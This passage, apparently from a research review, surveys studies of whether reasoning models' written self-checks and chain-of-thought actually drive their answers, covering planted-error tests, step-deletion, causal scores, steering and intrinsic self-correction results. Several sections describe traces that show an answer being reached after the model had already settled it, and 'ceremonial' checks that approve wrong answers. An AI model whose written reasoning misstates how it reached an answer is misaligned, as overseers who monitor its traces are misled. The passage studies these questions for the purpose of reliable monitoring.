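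They also appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." after a model had finished its first trace and let it continue, using 40 questions from each set. Qwen 3.5 9B's score rose from 10% to 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA. Guessing on four-option questions should score about 25%, so Qwen's initial 10% suggests that its first pass often failed to produce a usable answer. The extra pass may have helped by supplying one. Still, the changes show that text written after a complete attempt can alter the answer.

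### Information about whether the answer is right

All these methods look for the answer itself. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to predict whether an answer in the middle of a trace was correct. They split traces wherever the model wrote words such as "wait", "double-check" or "verify", and used another language model to find the answer in each piece and check whether it was correct. They then took the reasoning model's activations at the end of each piece, which is often just before the model begins a self-check.

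One of the models they tested was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces. Given one right and one wrong answer to problems from MATH, the larger collection that Math500 comes from, its probe scored the right one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a larger model on AIME problems, the figure was above 90%. The scores were also fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem used in training. Of the answers that the Llama probe scored at 0.9, roughly 90% were right. The probes carried over well from one set of school-level mathematics problems to another. But on logic puzzles, the Llama probe reached only 67% even after training on similar puzzles, and between 56% and 63% after training on mathematics.

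Some of this signal was present before the model had written the answer. On MATH, the probe classified 65% of answers correctly a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers were right, so a probe that called every answer right would have scored about 77%. The 84% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

A self-check that drew on this information would be sensitive to errors, because the signal differs between right and wrong answers. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The probe might also succeed partly by recognizing easy problems, on which most answers are right. Researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem to find out how much the probe detects about a particular answer.

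Zhang and colleagues also stopped the Llama model at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently.

### Testing an answer that is already settled

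When a model commits to an answer early, its trace shows the answer being reached later than it was. Someone reading R1's trace about the "New World Order" would think the question was still open after the model had in effect answered it. Boppana and colleagues therefore recommend that people who monitor models look at activations as well as text.

A late report can still contain a working check. An accountant who is sure of a total may still add the column again, and the second addition is useful if it would expose a mistake. Similarly, a model can be confident of an answer and still drop it when a check turns up a problem, as R1 did with the Python question. How early the model settled doesn't determine the detection rate or false-alarm rate of its later checks.

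To measure those rates, researchers would have to define commitment without hindsight, for instance as the first point where a probe's confidence passes 90%. They could then count how often later checks reported a problem when the answer at that point was right and when it was wrong. The R1 traces with confidence above 90% throughout can't be used for this, because that group excludes any trace in which a check overturned the answer. The early-exit experiments come closer, since they stop the reasoning at the first sign of confidence, but they report only the net effect on accuracy.

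Difficulty affects both when a model settles on an answer and what a check can find. On an easy recall question, the model may have the answer before it writes anything, and that answer is usually right, so a check has few errors to catch. When the model recalls a fact incorrectly, going through the options again may only produce the same error. On a calculation too long to do internally, the model has to write out some of the working before it can settle on an answer. Checks made along the way can still change the final answer, and a second method may expose an error in the first.

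Checking is therefore more useful on an easy calculation than on an easy recall question, even if the model gets both right equally often. This may help explain why Kang and colleagues found that later text corrected many of the errors on Math500, while Boppana and colleagues found so much idle text on MMLU. A model makes more errors on harder calculations but may be unable to catch them, as seems to have happened on AIME.

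## Does the answer depend on what the check says?

Experimenters test whether a self-check influences the answer by editing the trace and having the model answer again. Two of the standard edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which predates models trained to reason at length. The paper's main model had 175 billion parameters, and its traces averaged only four sentences.

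The first edit cut the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer. The second used another language model to rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the first model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the trace gave 20% instead of 24%, the model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

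How much the trace mattered depended on the task. On algebra word problems, removing the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The eight tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how often mistakes planted in the trace changed the answer. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the large one on seven of the eight tasks. Models seem to rely on a trace most when they can't reach the answer without it.

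Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, by Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, criticizes the comparison of answers with and without a trace for this reason. On the easiest science questions, Lanham's model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace. The two sets of answers must therefore agree on at least 92% of the questions, whether or not the model used its trace.

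Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole trace with a row of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. So that model gained nothing from the extra computation alone, which is some evidence against the idea that a self-check helps just by giving a model more tokens to write.

The planted-mistake test is weaker when a trace contains self-checks, because a model that notices the mistake and fixes it would end with an unchanged answer. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached its conclusion before reasoning. A four-sentence trace leaves little room to correct a mistake, but in a long modern trace, a working check could make it look as if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

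### Measuring one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues try to measure how much each step contributes to the answer. In a post about the first version of their paper, they explain that a step can matter in two ways. Sometimes the answer needs both the step and the earlier ones, so corrupting the step makes the answer wrong. Other times, either the step or the earlier ones would be enough. A check usually matters in the second way. If the original work is right, corrupting the check doesn't change the answer, and an experimenter who tried only that would conclude that the check was useless.

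They therefore measure each step twice. They treat every sentence as a step and add a random nonzero amount between −3 and 3 to each number in it. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then append "The final result is" and record the probability the model gives its original answer. The first measurement leaves the earlier steps intact, and the second also alters the numbers in those steps.

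Let $y$ be the answer the model gave after its full trace, $s$ the step and $s'$ its altered version, $C$ the earlier steps and $C'$ their altered version. The two effects are

$$E_{\text{nec}} = P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s'), \qquad E_{\text{suf}} = P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s').$$

The first is the necessity effect, which shows whether the answer needs the step when the rest of the work is sound. The second is the sufficiency effect, which shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest is not. The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of their sizes:

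$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{nec}}| + |E_{\text{suf}}|\right).$$

The check in the cinema trace is "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369". An altered version might read "18 × 22 = 411, and 407 − 38 = 370". Suppose that, with the first pass intact, the model gives 369 a probability of 0.98 after the real check and 0.97 after the altered one. The necessity effect is then 0.01. Suppose also that, when the numbers in the first pass are altered, the probability of 369 is 0.40 after the real check and 0.10 after the altered one. The sufficiency effect is then 0.30, and the score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. The check looks unnecessary when the first pass is right, but it has a large effect when the first pass is wrong.

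A score of 0.155 would be high. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces, the average step on AIME problems scored about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

### How many steps score near zero

Zhao and colleagues count the steps that score 0.005 or less, meaning the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% from Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, though some were checks. The post gives separate figures for self-checks in two small models. About 12% scored below 0.005 in the R1-trained Qwen model and 21% in the small Nemotron model, so most self-checks had at least a slight effect.

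All these shares depend on the cutoff. In one experiment on the small Nemotron model, steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero. With a cutoff of 0.03, most steps would probably count as decorative, since the average score in the Qwen model is about 0.03 and a few high scores pull it up. The scale is also insensitive when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If an altered check lowers the probability of 369 from 0.9999 to 0.999, the chance of some other answer rises tenfold, but the measured effect is less than 0.001.

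Zhao and colleagues tested whether low-scoring steps are dispensable by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and having the model answer again. It kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. Later steps tend to score higher, so the high-scoring steps they deleted probably included many that stated the answer.

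Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The paper gives the reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So the model could learn to do without much of the text, which saves money. But this doesn't show that the deleted steps contributed nothing, because when two steps are redundant, either can be removed without harm as long as the other stays.

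### Making a model use its check

Zhao and colleagues also collected cases like the one described earlier, in which a model ignored a correct self-check, used the altered numbers that preceded it, and got the wrong answer. They selected the cases for that outcome, so the collection doesn't show how often it happens.

They then tried to make the model use the check by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it reads. They computed the vector by averaging the activations for steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracting the average for steps that scored zero. Adding it to the activations for the check at the most responsive layer restored the right answer in about 51% of cases.

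Two more tests used steps with altered numbers. In the engagement test, the model had answered correctly despite the altered step, and steering was meant to make it follow the error. In the disengagement test, the altered step had misled the model, and steering in the opposite direction was meant to make it disregard the step. The table shows how often steering flipped the answer on MATH problems, compared with steering in a random direction. Each figure is for the layer with the highest rate.

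| Model | Engagement | Engagement, random direction | Disengagement | Disengagement, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's traces | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's traces | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The engagement results are good evidence that something inside these models affects whether they use a step. The disengagement results are weaker, especially for Llama, because random steering restored the right answer nearly as often. This also makes the 51% harder to interpret, since some of the recoveries may have come from disrupting a model that was following bad numbers rather than from making it read the check.

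### Do models follow their text more on harder tasks?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer on GSM8K, MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

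| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's traces | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without edits was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer more as a task becomes harder for the model.

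However, the edits on GSM8K changed numbers and operators, while those on the other two sets inserted false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of edit on easy and hard arithmetic with Gemma. The model followed changed numbers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the hard arithmetic. For false statements, the rate also rose with difficulty, from 6.5% to 18.6%. In their statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%, but this understates the effect of the kind of edit, which made a difference of 46 percentage points on the hard arithmetic. This is presumably because a wrong number enters the calculation directly and a false remark may not.

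Some of the gap between the three sets comes from scoring errors. Human reviewers of a random sample judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

The third model, which had learned from long reasoning traces, followed far fewer errors. But Jia and Mu edited only the solution it writes after its reasoning trace, so it may have taken the right answer from the unedited trace. Edits also had less effect late in a chain, where self-checks often come. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through, partly because a late error has less text left to affect.

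A model that doesn't follow a planted error may have ignored the text, or may have read it and corrected the error. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify these cases, but the share it labeled as ignoring the text ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The rate at which models follow planted errors therefore doesn't measure how well they repair them.

Jia and Mu had much less success with steering than Zhao and colleagues. In 726 cases where Gemma had ignored an edit, steering in a single direction never changed what it did. A combination of eight directions worked in 14 of 57 cases where it had followed an error. Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately, while Jia and Mu let it keep writing, which may have given it time to recover. The two groups also chose their directions differently, so it is unclear why their results differ.

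### Deleting sentences and planting errors in commercial models

Zhao's score requires probabilities that companies often don't release for commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a method that needs only the model's replies. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, 8.8% of removals changed GPT-5.4's answer and 4.8% changed Claude Opus 4.6's, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 92.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

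The figures could be low even if the written reasoning affected the answer. The prompt repeated the question next to the remaining sentences, so the model could solve the problem again or fill the gap from neighboring sentences. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, removing one sentence can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them. GPT-5.4's answer changed for only 0.1% of sentences about movie reviews, which would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. But if each route is enough by itself, a model with just two, such as a calculation and a check that repeats it, can lose any one sentence and still reach the same answer.

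The high figures may be partly due to a scoring problem. Basu and Chakraborty also gave the models the question with only one sentence of reasoning. On movie reviews, o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, even though the prompt included the review and there were two possible verdicts. Random guessing would match the original about half the time, so many of its replies probably contained no verdict that the scoring program could find. The same failure would make its answers appear to change whenever a sentence was removed. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault for Claude on a news-sorting task, and when they fixed it, the share of sentences that seemed to matter fell from 73% to 3.5%.

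In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. The test used 30 problems and four kinds of error: wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a missing step. A companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, explains that each model had to give one answer that followed the altered reasoning and another worked out from scratch. The models counted as faithful to the altered text in 56.1% of trials, with rates of 67% to 69% for the newest models and 35% to 42% for the smallest. Because the models were told to follow the text, the newer ones may just have been better at following instructions.

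Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered trace contained an error. They reported an error in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% of trials without one. When the trace was presented as a template of numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. Because the results differ so much between formats, neither reliably estimates how often these models would detect errors in their own traces. Measuring the models' sensitivity would also require a false-alarm rate.

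### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

These studies all found that a trace usually mixes text the answer depends on with text it doesn't. In Lanham's experiments and those of Jia and Mu, models also depended more on their text when they would have struggled without it. Zhao and colleagues found many low-scoring steps even on AIME problems, which could still fit this pattern if a model needs a long trace to solve a hard problem but can spare almost any single sentence of it.

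The studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about capable models. Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes to measure whether a model needs a trace, and found that a larger model's answer depended less on it. The other two studies measured how a model responds to the text it is given. Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models, and Saffarini found that newer models followed altered text more often. A more capable model could have less need for a trace and still be more influenced by the text when a trace is present.

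### When the edit changes what the model does

An edited trace is unusual input because it often contains a mistake the model wouldn't have made. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such text differently in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 additions of two three-digit numbers, with the working in a fixed form such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit in one step and looked at the next number the model wrote. Averaged over five steps, that number reflected the change 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

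They then looked at attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. For one of the steps, the model normally followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when the researchers held its attention to patterns recorded on unedited problems, and fell to 14.7% with patterns recorded on other edited problems. The model apparently detects that something is wrong and draws on other parts of the text. In an ordinary trace it may well rely on the number, so an editing test can make a step look less important than it is.

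Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, argue that editing text errs in the other direction. Their problems are chains of lookups in a list of made-up facts, such as finding the $r$ of $X$ and then the $q$ of the result. For each step, they worked out in advance which final answer a changed name should lead to. Editing the name in the text led Qwen3-4B to that answer 88.2% of the time. They also tried leaving the text unchanged and replacing the activations at that point with those from a run in which the step contained the other name, which led to the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. The gap was widest, at about 20 points, on the shortest chains.

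They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on a step. But when they replaced the activations for the original fact in the question, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time, which is also less than 88.2%. Replacing activations at one layer may therefore be a weaker intervention than changing the text. Edits to the additions are also easier for a model to detect than edits to the lookups, because a model that can add can recognize a wrong sum, but it has to check the list again to tell a made-up name from any other.

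The result also depends on whether the model must answer at once. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, models allowed to continue freely after an edit usually corrected the error openly. People read 60 of these continuations and found that only 3.3% kept the error to the end. Zhao and colleagues force an answer right after each step, so the answer can depend on an altered number that the model would have corrected a sentence later.

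### A step the answer ignores and a check that found nothing

Suppose an experimenter alters the check in the cinema trace and the model still answers 369. As with Li and colleagues' text replacements, this doesn't show whether the model ignores the check or uses it and had correctly found nothing to change. The first pass still supports 369, so the answer would stay the same in both cases.

Zhao's second measurement should separate the two, since a check that the model uses should affect the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. The measurement works only if altering those steps makes the answer uncertain. In one of their examples of a decorative check, a Nemotron model simplifies a trigonometric expression to $\cot x$ and then repeats the derivation. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not they had altered the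 earlier steps. But they alter only numbers, and $\cot x$ doesn't contain any, so the earlier steps still ended in the right answer and the check had no error to correct.

A fairer test would keep only the cases where altering the earlier work lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. It would report the sufficiency effect separately, with its sign, to show whether the original check restores the right answer. Zhao's published shares combine this effect with the necessity effect, regardless of whether each helped or hurt.

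There is also no independent record of what the model used, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, so nobody can say how often such a test would be wrong. Liu and colleagues partly solved this problem by training models to have known faults. Researchers could do the same for self-checks by training one model to recalculate every result and another to copy the earlier result into a check that looks identical. If both models got similar True-Thinking Scores, a low score in an ordinary model would be weak evidence about whether its checks were real.

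## Can models correct their own errors without outside feedback?

A simple test of whether a model's checks catch errors is to have it answer questions and review its answers, then count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it abandons. Researchers call the review intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside signal about whether its answers were wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, when optimism about it was high, and found that it mostly made models less accurate.

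They first prompted the model to answer the question, then prompted it to review what it wrote and report any problems, and finally prompted it to answer again using that feedback. They ran two rounds of this on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
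|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered every question in both sets, but the other models answered samples of 200, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions. Llama 2's losses are far too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

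### Why earlier gains disappeared

Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures, but they stopped the review as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct one. Revision therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Replacing each wrong answer with another option at random, and trying one more option if that failed, would fix half the errors and raise accuracy to about 88%.

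Other gains came from giving the model more attempts or fuller instructions. In one method, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's solutions before answering again. The method reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a writing task, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original prompt, first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

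A fair test of intrinsic self-correction therefore withholds the correct answers, compares methods that use the same number of responses, and gives the model equally good instructions for its first attempt. According to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argues that the literature often overstates self-correction because of impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations.

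### Does the wording of the request explain the losses?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that Huang's test was unfair to the models. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed when the prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you would find a snake in tall grass and correctly answered "field". Told to find problems, it noted that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When the prompt asked it to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

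They recommend neutral prompts and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% or 76.49%, depending on the form of the review, a gain of one or seven questions out of 1,221. Neutral wording prevented the collapse, but these results are very weak evidence that the model could correct itself. Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with a prompt stating that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models still lost accuracy.

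Liu and colleagues point out that if a model writes its verdict before its reasons, the written reasons can't have contributed to the verdict. GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to give the verdict first. When it had also written no reasoning for its original answer, reviewing in this order lowered its score by seven questions, while giving the reasons first raised it by seven. These differences are small, but the argument also applies to a self-check that opens with "Yes, that's correct" and then explains why.

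### When a review raises accuracy

Whether a review helps depends on more than how well it detects errors. Let $p$, $s$ and $f$ be the error rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate as before. Let $c$ be the chance that the model repairs an error it has detected, and $d$ the chance that it abandons a right answer after a false alarm. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = psc - (1-p)fd.$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. When it reviews them, it flags half of the wrong answers and corrects half of those, which gains 50 right answers. It also flags 10% of the 800 right answers and abandons 70% of those 80, which loses 56. Accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, even though the model flags wrong answers more often than right ones. An answer it doesn't flag has a 12% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for an answer before the review.

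A ceremonial check can also raise accuracy. For example, a model might get 80% of its answers wrong and flag half of all its answers, regardless of whether they are right. If it then corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and makes half of the flagged right answers wrong, it gains 20 percentage points and loses 5. The small model that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told to reconsider became more accurate in this way.

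Most studies report only how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls these the recovery rate and the harm rate. They correspond to the products $sc$ and $fd$, so a low recovery rate could mean that the model didn't detect its errors or that it detected them but couldn't fix them. Accuracy rises only if the ratio of recovery to harm exceeds the ratio of right first answers to wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of its first answers wrong must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and a model that gets 5% wrong must be more than 19 times as likely.

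The baseline for these counts is a model that ignores its first answer and tries again with the same chance of success on each question. On average, it would correct as many wrong answers as it changed correct answers to wrong ones. A clear net gain therefore means that the review added something, which could be a working check but could also be extra room to reason or a chance to put the answer in the required format.

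### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on GSM8K and two sets of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. BoolQ's questions are about a passage of text, and Corr2Cause's are about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The table shows how many models became more accurate after a review. In the table, "reasoning models" means the models trained on R1's traces, the Phi-4 reasoning models and gpt-oss-20b.

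| Questions | Reasoning models, better | Reasoning models, worse | Other models, better | Other models, worse | Other models, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

After a review, reasoning models usually scored higher on arithmetic and causal questions and lower on reading questions, while the other models were about evenly split between gains and losses on everything except reading. Many of the changes were a fraction of a point. Some reasoning models may have improved because the review let them finish their reasoning. In the GSM8K test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of the 1,319 first traces were cut off at a limit of 1,024 tokens.

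Other models also started from oddly low scores. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model got 81.6% of a GSM8K sample right at the first attempt. At the rates in Zhang's test, a model starting from 81.6% would lose about 9 points. Tie and colleagues found a loss of 9.9 points with a procedure like Huang's, though their prompts differed from Zhang's.

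When Phi-4-reasoning-plus reviewed its GSM8K answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong answers and changed 31 of the 1,220 right answers to wrong ones. A wrong answer was more than ten times as likely to become right as a right answer was to become wrong, but accuracy still fell slightly because there were so few errors to correct. The change in accuracy alone would therefore make the review look useless, even though it corrected more than a quarter of the errors.

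OLMo-3-7B provides a much clearer case of ceremonial checking. Its prompt told it to act as a verifier and to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. On GSM8K, it explicitly approved 869 answers, and the scoring rule kept another 432 by default. None of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only 533 were right, so at least 336 of the 869 approved answers were wrong. The prompt encouraged the model to keep its answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because Llama 3.1 8B called for a change 731 times in a test of the same type.

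Zhang also varied the wording of the review prompt for 11 models on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell under all five versions, but least under the neutral one. Prompts that pushed models harder to switch led them to fix more wrong answers but to change even more correct answers to wrong ones. This fits the argument that biased prompts make self-correction look worse, but neutral wording wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

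### Tasks where an answer is easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested five commercial and open models on tasks chosen because a second look might help in different ways. SAT problems were at one extreme. In these, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires putting the values into the formula. Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, were at the other extreme. The table shows how often a review repaired a wrong answer or led the model to abandon a right one, calculated from the counts in the paper.

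| Model | SAT, repaired | SAT, abandoned | Expert exam, repaired | Expert exam, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models repaired at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all of their right ones, so their reviews were sensitive to errors. Gemini Pro's 100% repair rate is based on only a few problems, because only 3% of its answers were wrong, but the other models had many more wrong answers to repair.

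On the expert exam, all five models were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, yet their accuracy rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5% even though it abandoned about three-quarters of its correct answers. Guessing would give 11% on questions with nine options, so if there were fewer options, random changes alone would tend to raise accuracy. The counts look more like the result of guessing again than of checking, though Stav and colleagues present the results as modest improvements.

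Part of the contrast may come from the prompts, which requested a revised answer directly in the SAT test but a written critique first in the exam test. But Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. They had two language models rate how easily someone could verify the answers to each task, and reviews helped more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). This supports the prediction that checks help more when answers are easy to judge. The test is incomplete because it measures gains in accuracy rather than $s-f$ and relies on ratings from models.

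A review can't distinguish good answers from bad ones if it approves or rejects all of them. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives one-word clues to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns after a review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved on the same game, two of them significantly, so the drop came from how Haiku 4.5 responded to the task.

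The strongest model, Gemini Pro, improved less than most. On the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, its score rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning, which would leave fewer errors for a separate review to fix.

### Comparing methods of review

In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues compared several self-correction methods on nine models and seven sets of questions. Two of the four methods that used no outside help raised the models' average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to about 92%. But just prompting the models to reason step by step also gave 92%. The gain over the plain prompt therefore doesn't show that the models corrected anything, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave about poor first prompts.

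The same two methods beat step-by-step prompting on MATH by 7 and 9 points, so not all the gains disappear this way. They raised accuracy on GPQA by around 20 points, but the average before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that gain probably came from models that had at first failed to produce a usable answer.

Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points. Tie and colleagues explain that the method was designed to work with tools. Its prompt may also have contributed, because it describes the model's previous attempt as unsuccessful even when that attempt was right.

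CorrectBench also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones. It used Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its answer, answers them separately, and then revises. Across three difficult sets of questions, Claude fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Such a large difference is hard to explain without some sensitivity to errors. But accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, because Claude had already answered 88.3% correctly. It fixed 52% of its errors there, but it also lost 7% of a much larger number of right answers. On GPQA, where it started at 32.3%, it gained 10.9 points.

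Tie and colleagues conclude that additional self-correction does little for reasoning models because these models already check themselves. The evidence comes from only two models in their correction tests. DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1's reasoning, started at 95.1% on GSM8K and changed by between −0.3 and +4.0 points, excluding Reflexion. QwQ-32B improved by 30 points with Chain-of-Verification, but its first answers were right only 63% of the time, less often than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Its improvement may be another case of a review repairing a badly measured first attempt.

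### When many answers are possible

Most of the tasks so far have a single right answer or a mechanical test for one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) studied a more open task with explicit rules. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people look past an obvious answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and it couldn't copy a published one.

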